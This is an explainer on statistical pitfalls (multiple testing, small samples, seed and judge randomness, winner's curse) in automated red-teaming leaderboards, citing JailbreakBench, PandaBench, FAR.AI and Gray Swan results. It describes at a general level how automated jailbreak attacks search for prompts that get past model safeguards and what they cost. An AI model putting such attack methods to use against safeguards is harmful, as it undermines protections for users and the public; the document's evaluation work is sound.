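# Multiple testing and researcher degrees of freedom in automated red-teaming leaderboards

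## How automated red-teaming leaderboards produce their scores

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out whether it will produce output that its developer has tried to prevent, such as help with building a weapon. Researchers call a prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards a jailbreak. People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand, which was slow, and researchers have since largely moved to automating the work, as Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues noted in *JailbreakBench* (2024).

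An automated red-teaming leaderboard is a public table of results from automated attacks on AI models. Some leaderboards rank attack methods by how often they succeed. Others rank models by how well they resist attacks, and those rankings may come to influence decisions outside research. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public procurement.

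Each rank summarizes many measurements, all partly affected by chance. With enough comparisons, a few will look like real differences even where none exist, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. False wins can also come from researcher degrees of freedom, which are the choices about design, analysis and reporting that researchers can still make after seeing results. Both problems arise from how scores are produced.

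### From one request to one number

A score starts with an objective, which is one harmful request that an attack tries to get answered. A benchmark is a fixed set of objectives. The attack turns each objective into a prompt. Simple attacks put the request into fixed wording or encode it; others search, sending many prompts and keeping what works, often with a second language model writing the candidates. The target is the model under attack, along with any filters its provider runs around it. Once the target has responded, a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a rule that looks for refusals, a trained classifier or another language model, and all of these make mistakes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objectives for which the judge records a success:

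$$\text{ASR}(A, M, J) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(A(g_i)),\, g_i\big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ objectives, $A$ the attack, $M$ the target and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. An attack's ASR is therefore specific to a target, a set of objectives and a judge. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PANDAGUARD*, counted a success only when the judge gave a response the top score of 10, and a lower threshold could only have raised their figures. ASR also depends on the budget, which is the number of attempts, responses or computing steps an attack may use per objective. In one record in JailbreakBench's public archive, an attack used 30 queries on a single objective and had succeeded by the fifth.

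FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard shows how many steps can separate a single response from a published rank. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues, describes 360 objectives, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. It ran 1,500 of these attacks, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

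The search first tested each of 1,500 variants on four models, using 8 objectives in each of five domains. This produced 240,000 verdicts across 30,000 combinations of variant, model and domain. Three automated evaluators scored each response: one for compliance, one for relevance, and one for how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three to count as a success. Combinations that succeeded on at least 4 of the 8 objectives were tested on 24 new ones, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were tested on the domain's full set of 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a "universal jailbreak". The leaderboard reports how many universal jailbreaks the search found for each model and the estimated cost to an attacker of finding one, but not the thousands of ASRs behind those figures.

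### What the public leaderboards rank

Two benchmarks from 2024 are the usual reference points, though both are now dated. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, covered 18 attacks, 33 models and three judges, according to Shen and colleagues. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, used 100 objectives in ten categories and published the attack prompts so that others could rerun them. Its leaderboard tracked both attacks and defenses, meaning add-ons that try to detect or weaken an attack. Chao and colleagues standardized the objectives, the judge and the text-generation settings, but deliberately left the attacks' implementation open because they expected attacks to differ with the defense they face. This is sensible security practice, but it means that part of any gap between two attacks' scores may be due to who adapted them.

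PandaGuard, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), is larger. It implements 19 attacks and 12 defenses, and its benchmark, PandaBench, tested the attacks and nine of the defenses on 49 models, using four judges to score the results. The models in the paper all predate June 2025. The live version, the *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard*, was still online in August 2026, with separate views for models, attacks, defenses and types of harm. The model with the lowest score gets the gold medal, regardless of its margin over the runner-up.

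In FAR.AI's July 2026 results, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding the first one cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The expert's 500 variants yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues report this as a cost of more than $14,000. Some newer models appear on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. As of December 2, 2026, the tracker ranked 54 models by the chance that a single attempt breaks their safeguards, with separate rankings for chemical and biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

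The newest ranking, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), was published on December 1 and covers 56 models. Its score combines five evaluations, only one of which involves attacks, and rises when a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so a closed model can get credit for filters that an open one lacks. The Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead measures how much a model's safety score drops under attack.

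### Three claims that need different evidence

The easiest conclusion to draw from a leaderboard is that a particular target can be broken. One success establishes this if someone else can reproduce it and a person has read the response and agrees that it is harmful. Reproduction matters because success rates can change from one session to the next, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*. Multiple testing does not weaken a reproduced break. If a researcher tried 10,000 prompts and one of them works every time, the target is breakable. But knowing that a target can be broken does little to tell models apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that every frontier system the institute tested had been vulnerable, while the time needed ranged from 10 minutes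 to 7 hours.

Ranking one attack above another requires comparing their success rates, and a single success is very little evidence of a rate. In PandaBench, RandomSearch had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) at 24%, ahead of a fixed template at 15%. Against the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, however, RandomSearch scored 0%, while two attacks with lower averages each scored 10%. The ranking therefore depends on which models are targeted, and a small gap may not reappear in a second run because results vary by chance.

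Claims that one model is safer than another have the same weakness, and they also depend on how safety is defined. Scores can differ in their estimand, the quantity they are meant to estimate. Gray Swan estimates the chance of a break per attempt, while FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding one reliable jailbreak. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if both measurements were correct. Results also depend on which attacks are used. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models, so their zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show which of the two is safer.

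Close scores are common. When Shen and colleagues ordered their 49 models by average attack success rate (ASR) without defenses, the scores ranged from 0.3% to 38.8%, but 37 of the 48 pairs of adjacent models were less than one percentage point apart. The difference between the top and bottom of that list is very likely real, but the order in the middle is much harder to defend.

### The statistical vocabulary

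Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 objectives. If those objectives represent a wider population of harmful requests, another 100 from that population would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent objectives, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/100} \approx 0.049$, or about 5 percentage points.

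The usual 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so this attack's ASR of 40% would have an interval from about 30% to 50%. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. This simple method is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many red-teaming scores lie, and Timm and colleagues use a version called the Wilson interval that is more reliable there. For Grok 4.5's 63 successes among 1,000 random variants, the Wilson interval runs from about 5.0% to 8.0%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18 it runs from 1.1% to 2.8%. These intervals do not overlap, so luck in drawing the variants is a poor explanation for the difference between the two models.

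For a model with no successes, the same interval runs from 0% to about 0.4%, so a few working jailbreaks per thousand could exist even though none were observed. FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 comes from similar reasoning. Its formula divides by the number of successes, which is impossible at zero, so the team used 3, roughly the largest expected number still compatible with seeing none at 95% confidence. Doubling the number of failed variants would double the price, so the figure reflects how long FAR.AI searched as well as how strong the model is.

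Comparing two attacks requires a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference between them. Suppose attacks A and B are run on the same 100 objectives and get the same verdict on 80. On the other 20, A alone succeeds 14 times and B alone 6 times, which puts A ahead by 8 points. Under the null hypothesis, each of those 20 objectives would be as likely to favor A as B. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.12, so the 8-point lead is weak evidence of a difference. The p-value is not the probability that the attacks are equally good, which would also depend on how plausible a difference was to begin with.

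Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where the null hypothesis is in fact true: a declared win for A over an equally good B. With that threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good attacks ends this way. (Papers on judges also use "false positive" for a harmless response that the judge marks as a success. That is an error about one response, whereas the statistical kind concerns a whole comparison.)

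In their cost model, Timm and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a jailbreak's true success rate is exactly 75%. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing such a jailbreak and want an 80% chance of passing one whose true rate is 85%. That 80% is the test's power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Meeting both requirements takes 103 objectives, and the jailbreak must succeed on at least 85 of them. The leaderboard's own threshold of 54 out of 72 is more lenient, and a variant with a true rate of 70% would meet it about one time in five.

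### Counting the comparisons

Consider a modest leaderboard with 10 attacks, 10 targets, 2 judges and 5 categories of objectives. Its authors run everything with 3 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in an attack or a model's output. The number of separate scores is

$$10 \times 10 \times 2 \times 3 \times 5 = 3{,}000.$$

Averaging over the seeds leaves 1,000 scores, which allow 9,000 pairwise comparisons. Ten attacks form 45 pairs, and each pair can be compared on ten targets, under two judges and in five categories, for a total of 45 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 4,500 comparisons. Comparing pairs of targets in the same way gives another 4,500. Even if all the attacks were equally good and all the targets equally safe, about 450 of the 9,000 differences would be significant at the 0.05 level. If an author highlights only the ten most striking differences, readers can't tell how surprising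 they are without knowing that they were picked from 9,000.

Real tables are bigger, and PandaBench's has 19 attacks, 49 models and four judges. That allows 33,516 comparisons between attacks (171 pairs of attacks × 49 models × 4 judges) and 89,376 between models (1,176 pairs of models × 19 attacks × 4 judges). Neither count includes the defenses or the categories of harm.

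## How large a difference chance alone can produce

Chance alone can separate the scores of two equally good attacks, which matters when a leaderboard allows thousands of comparisons. Suppose two attacks each have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and researchers test each on its own random sample of 100 objectives. The measured ASRs will differ by 10 points or more about 18% of the time.

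### Standard errors at common benchmark sizes

The standard error of an ASR measured on $n$ objectives is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate. It is largest when $p$ is 50%, and halving it takes four times as many objectives. The table gives the standard error in percentage points. The last column shows how far apart two attacks must score to differ significantly at the 0.05 level, if each is tested on its own sample of objectives. That gap is wider than the margin of error on one score because both scores vary.

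| Objectives | Standard error at an ASR of 10% or 90% | At 25% or 75% | At 50% | Significant gap between two attacks near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 520 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 6.1 |

The last row is the size of AdvBench. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes AdvBench and the 400-prompt HarmBench as the two most widely cited adversarial benchmarks. Many evaluations are smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that commonly used jailbreak datasets typically hold 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often run only part of one. It lists papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and notes that many papers explain how they selected prompts poorly or not at all. For 75 successes on 150 prompts, it gives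 a 95% interval for the success rate of 41.7% to 58.3%.

Samples are this small mainly because attacks take so much compute. GCG, an attack that uses the target's internal gradients to search for an effective string of text, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small datasets, which is that they make research faster and cheaper and still reveal large effects. That seems right for a proof of concept. If a new attack raises the ASR from 10% to 90%, 50 objectives are enough to show that it works, but ranking it against a close rival takes a larger sample.

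Scores for separate categories of harm are based on even fewer prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. With 24 prompts, an ASR near 50% for one attack has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Across the benchmark's eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, but it fell for three systems. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including errors by the automated judges and models that recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse it. Chance could also explain a small fall, since an unsafe rate of 11%, measured with one response to each of 264 prompts, has a standard error of about 2 points.

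### The power to detect a real difference

Chance can also hide real differences. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 50% of objectives and attack B on 60%, and researchers again test each on its own 100 objectives. The standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.07,$$

or 7 points. The measured gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant, which happens only about 30% of the time. Most such studies would therefore miss a real 10-point advantage, and those that found it would overstate it. To detect the gap 80% of the time, researchers need

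$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

objectives per attack. The 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, automates this kind of calculation.

Halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the number of objectives needed to detect it. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 objectives per attack. Telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700, and most neighboring models in PandaBench are less than one percentage point apart. Very safe models are also hard to compare because the gaps between their harm rates are small. Kaur simulated a test comparing harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. With 520 prompts per model, the power was 22.6%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test.

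OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that the model o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than its rivals. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that o1 handled 232 of 250 harmless prompts correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222, a difference with a p-value of about 0.12. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 led by 274 to 247, with a p-value of about 0.004, so the public data supported only the claim about harmful requests. That lead shrank to 92% against 90% when people checked the verdicts, but the change reflected judge error rather than sample size. Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall finding because the company also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

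The same arithmetic weakens one of their demonstrations. To show that small implementation details matter, they ran GCG on 100 prompts with two versions of the formatting that wraps each message, and got ASRs of 77% and 85%. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the difference has a p-value of about 0.15. But both runs used the same 100 prompts, just as o1 and Claude answered the same 250, and a test for separate samples ignores this.

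### Testing both attacks on the same objectives

Some objectives are easy for almost any attack, and others are hard for all of them. If two attacks are tested on separate samples of objectives, one can score higher just because its sample was easier. Testing both on the same objectives removes that source of luck, provided the analysis compares their results objective by objective.

The standard method for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test. It sets aside the objectives on which the attacks agree. If A alone succeeds on $b$ objectives and B alone on $c$, the test statistic is

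$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}},$$

and the difference is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the earlier example with 100 shared objectives, the split of 14 to 6 gives $z = 1.79$ and a p-value of about 0.07. If the two ASRs were 40% and 32%, a test that treated them as separate samples would give about 0.24 for the same results.

The p-value of 0.12 given earlier for this example came from the exact test, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, with a false-positive rate that never exceeded 3.7% at a nominal level of 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, whose false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. It subtracts the probability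 of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.08 here, so A's lead is still not significant. With a split of 14 to 5, however, the exact test gives 0.064 and the mid-p test 0.041, so researchers should choose the version before they see the data.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of objectives needed. If the true rates are again 50% and 60%, and the two attacks get the same verdict on 80% of objectives, the power with 100 shared objectives is about 60%, compared with 30% for separate samples. About 155 shared objectives are enough for 80% power. Pairing does not help if the two attacks' verdicts are unrelated. It also requires the verdict on each objective, which most published tables of percentages leave out.

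### Near-duplicate objectives

All these calculations treat objectives as independent, but some aren't. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counts 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the roughly 500 entries in AdvBench. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others.

In the extreme case, all 24 objectives succeed or fail together while the other 476 are independent. The variance such a block contributes is proportional to the square of its size, so these 24 objectives add as much variance as 576 independent ones. The ASR on all 500 is then as precise as an ASR on about 238 independent objectives.

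Correlation is usually weaker than that but spread over more of the benchmark. For clusters of average size $m$ and correlation $\rho$ within each cluster, a standard approximation of the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Kaur gives examples with clusters of 10 and 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each cluster. A benchmark of 520 prompts is then equivalent to about 274 independent prompts with clusters of 10, and about 153 with clusters of 25. Corrections on real tests can be just as large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors for a reading test tripled after accounting for questions that share a passage.

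Many of the successful attack variants in a large search may also be versions of a single idea. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of jailbreaks from the building blocks each pair of variants shares. If every variant has the same composition, the effective number is one, however many succeeded.

### Four sources of randomness

The draw of objectives is only one reason a second run can give a different ASR. Most attacks search at random, so a new seed can lead to a different prompt. The target samples its words at random, to a degree set by its temperature, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A judge that is a language model can give different verdicts on the same response.

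*New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, the questions add no uncertainty because they are given. For the wider population they are a sample, so the confidence intervals are wider. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. Anyone who concludes from a leaderboard that one attack is generally stronger is making a claim about the wider population, so the draw of objectives adds uncertainty to that conclusion.

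Random sampling by the target model can change whether it refuses a harmful prompt, and a single run cannot show this variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports 70,080 responses from four fairly small open models. As the seed and temperature changed, the models refused in some runs and complied in others on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model. A single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. Lower temperatures reduced the variation, but responses to some prompts still switched between refusal and compliance at a temperature of zero.

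Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm varied several sources of randomness in one study. They ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) with five seeds on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard served as judges. They also proposed a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a jailbreak only if it is rated harmful in all $k$ repeated evaluations. The usual ASR corresponds to $k = 1$.

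| What Monteuuis and colleagues varied | Effect on the ASR |
|---|---|
| Harmful verdicts required in the final scoring, from 1 to 10 | Fell by 12 to 24 points |
| Judge's temperature in the final scoring, from 0 to 1 | Fell by 15 to 54 points |
| Target's temperature in the final scoring, from 0 to 1 | Changed by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Seed of the attack | Varied by up to 20 points in most setups and 50 in the worst |
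| Harmful verdicts required during the attack's search, from 1 to 10 | Rose by 12 to 30 points |
| Judge's temperature during the search | Varied by up to 8 points in most setups and 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |

The 54-point effect is for Crescendo, whose ASR fell from 86% to 32% when ten harmful verdicts were required instead of one. The paper's introduction calls this effect inflation, but the results show a fall. With the judge's temperature at zero, requiring ten verdicts made no difference, so the judge's randomness caused the drop in the table's first row. The order of the attacks did not change, with PAIR still ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

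These figures are rough. Monteuuis and colleagues mention an evaluation set of 10 prompts, but their appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 runs. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with their source of prompts, JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful objectives. For an ASR near 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 independent prompts and 0.7 with 5,000. Requiring more harmful verdicts can never raise an ASR, so the direction of the first effect is reliable, but its size could be quite different on another set of prompts.

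### Why more seeds do not replace more objectives

Running everything again with new seeds is the obvious response to randomness, and it does help up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. If a model or attack runs $K$ times on each of $n$ objectives,

$$\text{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the true success rate on an objective, which varies between objectives, and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the variance of a single run on a given objective, averaged over objectives. Adding objectives shrinks both terms, but running each objective more times shrinks only the second.

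In Miller's example, true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Running each objective four times instead of once halves the variance of the measured average success rate, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 100 objectives, four runs each lower the standard error from 5 percentage points to 3.5, and further runs can never bring it below 2.9. Running 400 objectives once each takes the same total number of runs and gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

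Treating every run as a new objective is worse, because it makes the result look more precise than it is. Under the same assumptions, the standard error for 100 objectives with five seeds each is about 3.4 points, but entering 500 into the binomial formula gives 2.2. Kaur found a related ambiguity in the published safety results for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 of the prompts. Those figures give a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not a rate per response, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

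Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested how best to spend a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added new questions first and then new wordings. On 141 safety items, random variation between repeats made up less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Extra repeats would therefore have reduced the variance very little, while a second or third judge would have reduced it much more.

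*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that asking each question several times is often very useful in paired comparisons. When two models tend to fail the same questions, pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty. Much of what remains is randomness in their answers, which repetition helps average out. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing alone reduced the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to 8, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

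Wang's data come from tests of ability, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to red teaming. Two variants of one attack probably have low success rates on the same objectives, so repeats should help a lot in comparing them. Unrelated attacks may do poorly on different objectives, and pairing can't cancel that variation. The benefit of repeats is also limited in paired comparisons. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

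### What a clean result can show

For a model that resists every prompt in a benchmark, the most useful figure is the upper bound on its true attack success rate. With no successes in 520 independent prompts, that bound is about 0.57% at 95% confidence.

Kaur also asks how much such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is some worrying value $p$, and that it is half of that. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

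$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

A ratio near 1 means the result barely distinguishes the two rates, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 520 prompts, the ratio depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

| Worrying harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Prompts needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 |
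| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 29,956 |

If someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, a clean result would lower the probability they give a 1% harm rate from 50% to about 7%. For a 0.1% rate, it would fall only to about 44%. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide good evidence against fairly common failures, but it is nearly useless for rare ones, which may be the most dangerous. Near-duplicate prompts weaken the evidence further because they make a clean result more likely at any harm rate.

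Even a strong clean result applies only to the kinds of prompts and attacks used. A weak attack fails against both safe and unsafe models, so Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the same procedure is run on a model known to have the dangerous capability. In one illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is then 9 times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If the campaign still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model.

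These ratios apply to whole campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last response, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or seed.

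## Why the best of many results is usually overstated

A researcher who tries 20 versions of an attack and reports the best score usually reports a score that is too high. The top score tends to be partly due to chance, and that part won't carry over to new objectives. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. It arises even if the researcher is honest and each of the 20 scores is unbiased on its own.

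### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose $K$ variants of an attack all have the same true ASR, $\mu$, and each measured score is $\mu$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $s$. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one score is at most $x$. The highest score is at most $x$ only if all $K$ scores are, which has probability $F(x)^K$. From this, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, derive the average excess of the highest score over the truth:

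$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] - \mu = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - F(x)^K\big)\,dx$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power $K$ makes it smaller, so the integral is positive whenever there are at least two variants and any noise.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the excess is a fixed multiple of $s$. The table gives that multiple and its effect on the best score for an attack with a true ASR of 50% on 100 objectives, where $s$ is 5 percentage points. The last column shows how often the usual 95% confidence interval around the best score contains the true rate.

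| Variants tried | Average excess | Upper bound on the average excess | Excess with 100 objectives | 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 1.18*s* | 2.8 points | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 1.79*s* | 5.8 points | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 2.15*s* | 7.7 points | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87*s* | 2.45*s* | 9.3 points | 60% |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 2.80*s* | 11.2 points | 28% |

The best of 20 equally good variants would therefore score about 59% on average, although its true rate is 50%. Testing 10 variants instead of 1 raises the expected best score by 7.7 points, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 3.5 more.

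The upper bound is $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$, and it has a short proof. Write $\varepsilon_k$ for the noise in variant $k$'s score and $M$ for the largest of these. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\big] = K e^{t^2s^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second holds because the largest term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the sum, and the third is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln K/t + ts^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The proof doesn't use independence, so the bound also holds for variants with correlated scores.

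A confidence interval doesn't correct the overstatement, because it is centered on the inflated score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the reported scores of automatically tuned systems with simulated reference values and found that the winner's score was consistently biased upward. Putting a standard interval around that score did not change the bias.

These figures apply to a researcher who presents the best of $K$ scores as the score to expect. They don't apply to an attacker who can try all $K$ variants on every objective, which is a real advantage, or to a researcher who designs each variant using earlier scores.

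### Variants that share their luck

The table assumes independent noise, as if each variant ran on its own sample of objectives. In practice, researchers run all their variants on the same benchmark, so the effect of an easy or hard set cancels out, as in a paired comparison. Only noise that differs between variants can affect which one ranks first.

If every pair of variants has the same correlation $\rho$ between their noise, the average excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For two attacks with true rates of 50% that get the same verdict on a share $a$ of objectives, the correlation is $2a - 1$. Variants that agree on 80% of objectives have a correlation of 0.6, and the excess for the best of 20 falls from 9.3 points to 5.9. If they agree on 95%, it falls to 3.0. Testing small changes to one attack therefore probably inflates the top score much less than testing unrelated attacks.

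Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect on Orcetra, a tool they had built to choose and train prediction models for tables of data. Orcetra had beaten two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets, and the p-value for the comparison with FLAML was $9.5 \times 10^{-46}$. But Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best, while the other two tools chose their models on training data and used the test data once. The tiny p-value could not rule out this bias, because the significance test only checked whether Orcetra won more often than it lost, and a bias in its favor on every dataset would produce that result too.

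Zhang and Zhao then reran the search and recorded, for each dataset, the highest test score among the candidates and the test score of the candidate that scored highest on a separate validation set. The gap between the two averaged 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of the 1.30 points they had calculated from $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The average gap grew with the number of candidates, from 0.11 points with 2 to 0.13 with 10 and 0.27 with 80. The gap was zero on two thirds of the datasets, because choosing by test score and choosing by validation score gave equally good models, and it was 3.25 points on one dataset.

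The paper attributes the shortfall to the shared test rows, because luck common to all candidates cancels out. That very likely explains a large part of it, but there are other reasons. The bound assumed 40 candidates, while the rerun had a median of 16. Even for 40 independent candidates, the bound is about a quarter higher than the exact expectation. The gap was also measured from a candidate already selected on validation, while the bound is measured from the average candidate. The ratio of one fifth therefore should not be applied to other benchmarks. The paper's numbers may still change, because it appeared with placeholders for some figures, marked as waiting for the corrected run to finish.

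The bias was only 0.27 points, but it raised Orcetra's share of wins on 104 datasets from 32.7%, when choosing by validation score, to 37.5%, when choosing by test score. Many of the contests were very close. In the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead on classification tasks was only 0.10 points. The rest of its advantage came mostly from computing time, since it had used a median of 120 seconds on a nominal budget of 60. Correcting both faults reduced its share of wins on 143 datasets from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its leads over the two rivals were no longer significant.

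### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about the winner's curse in AI rankings concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes against it.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the score they preferred. They sampled 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 models to Meta, all tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The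 Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and refers instead to one provider that tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

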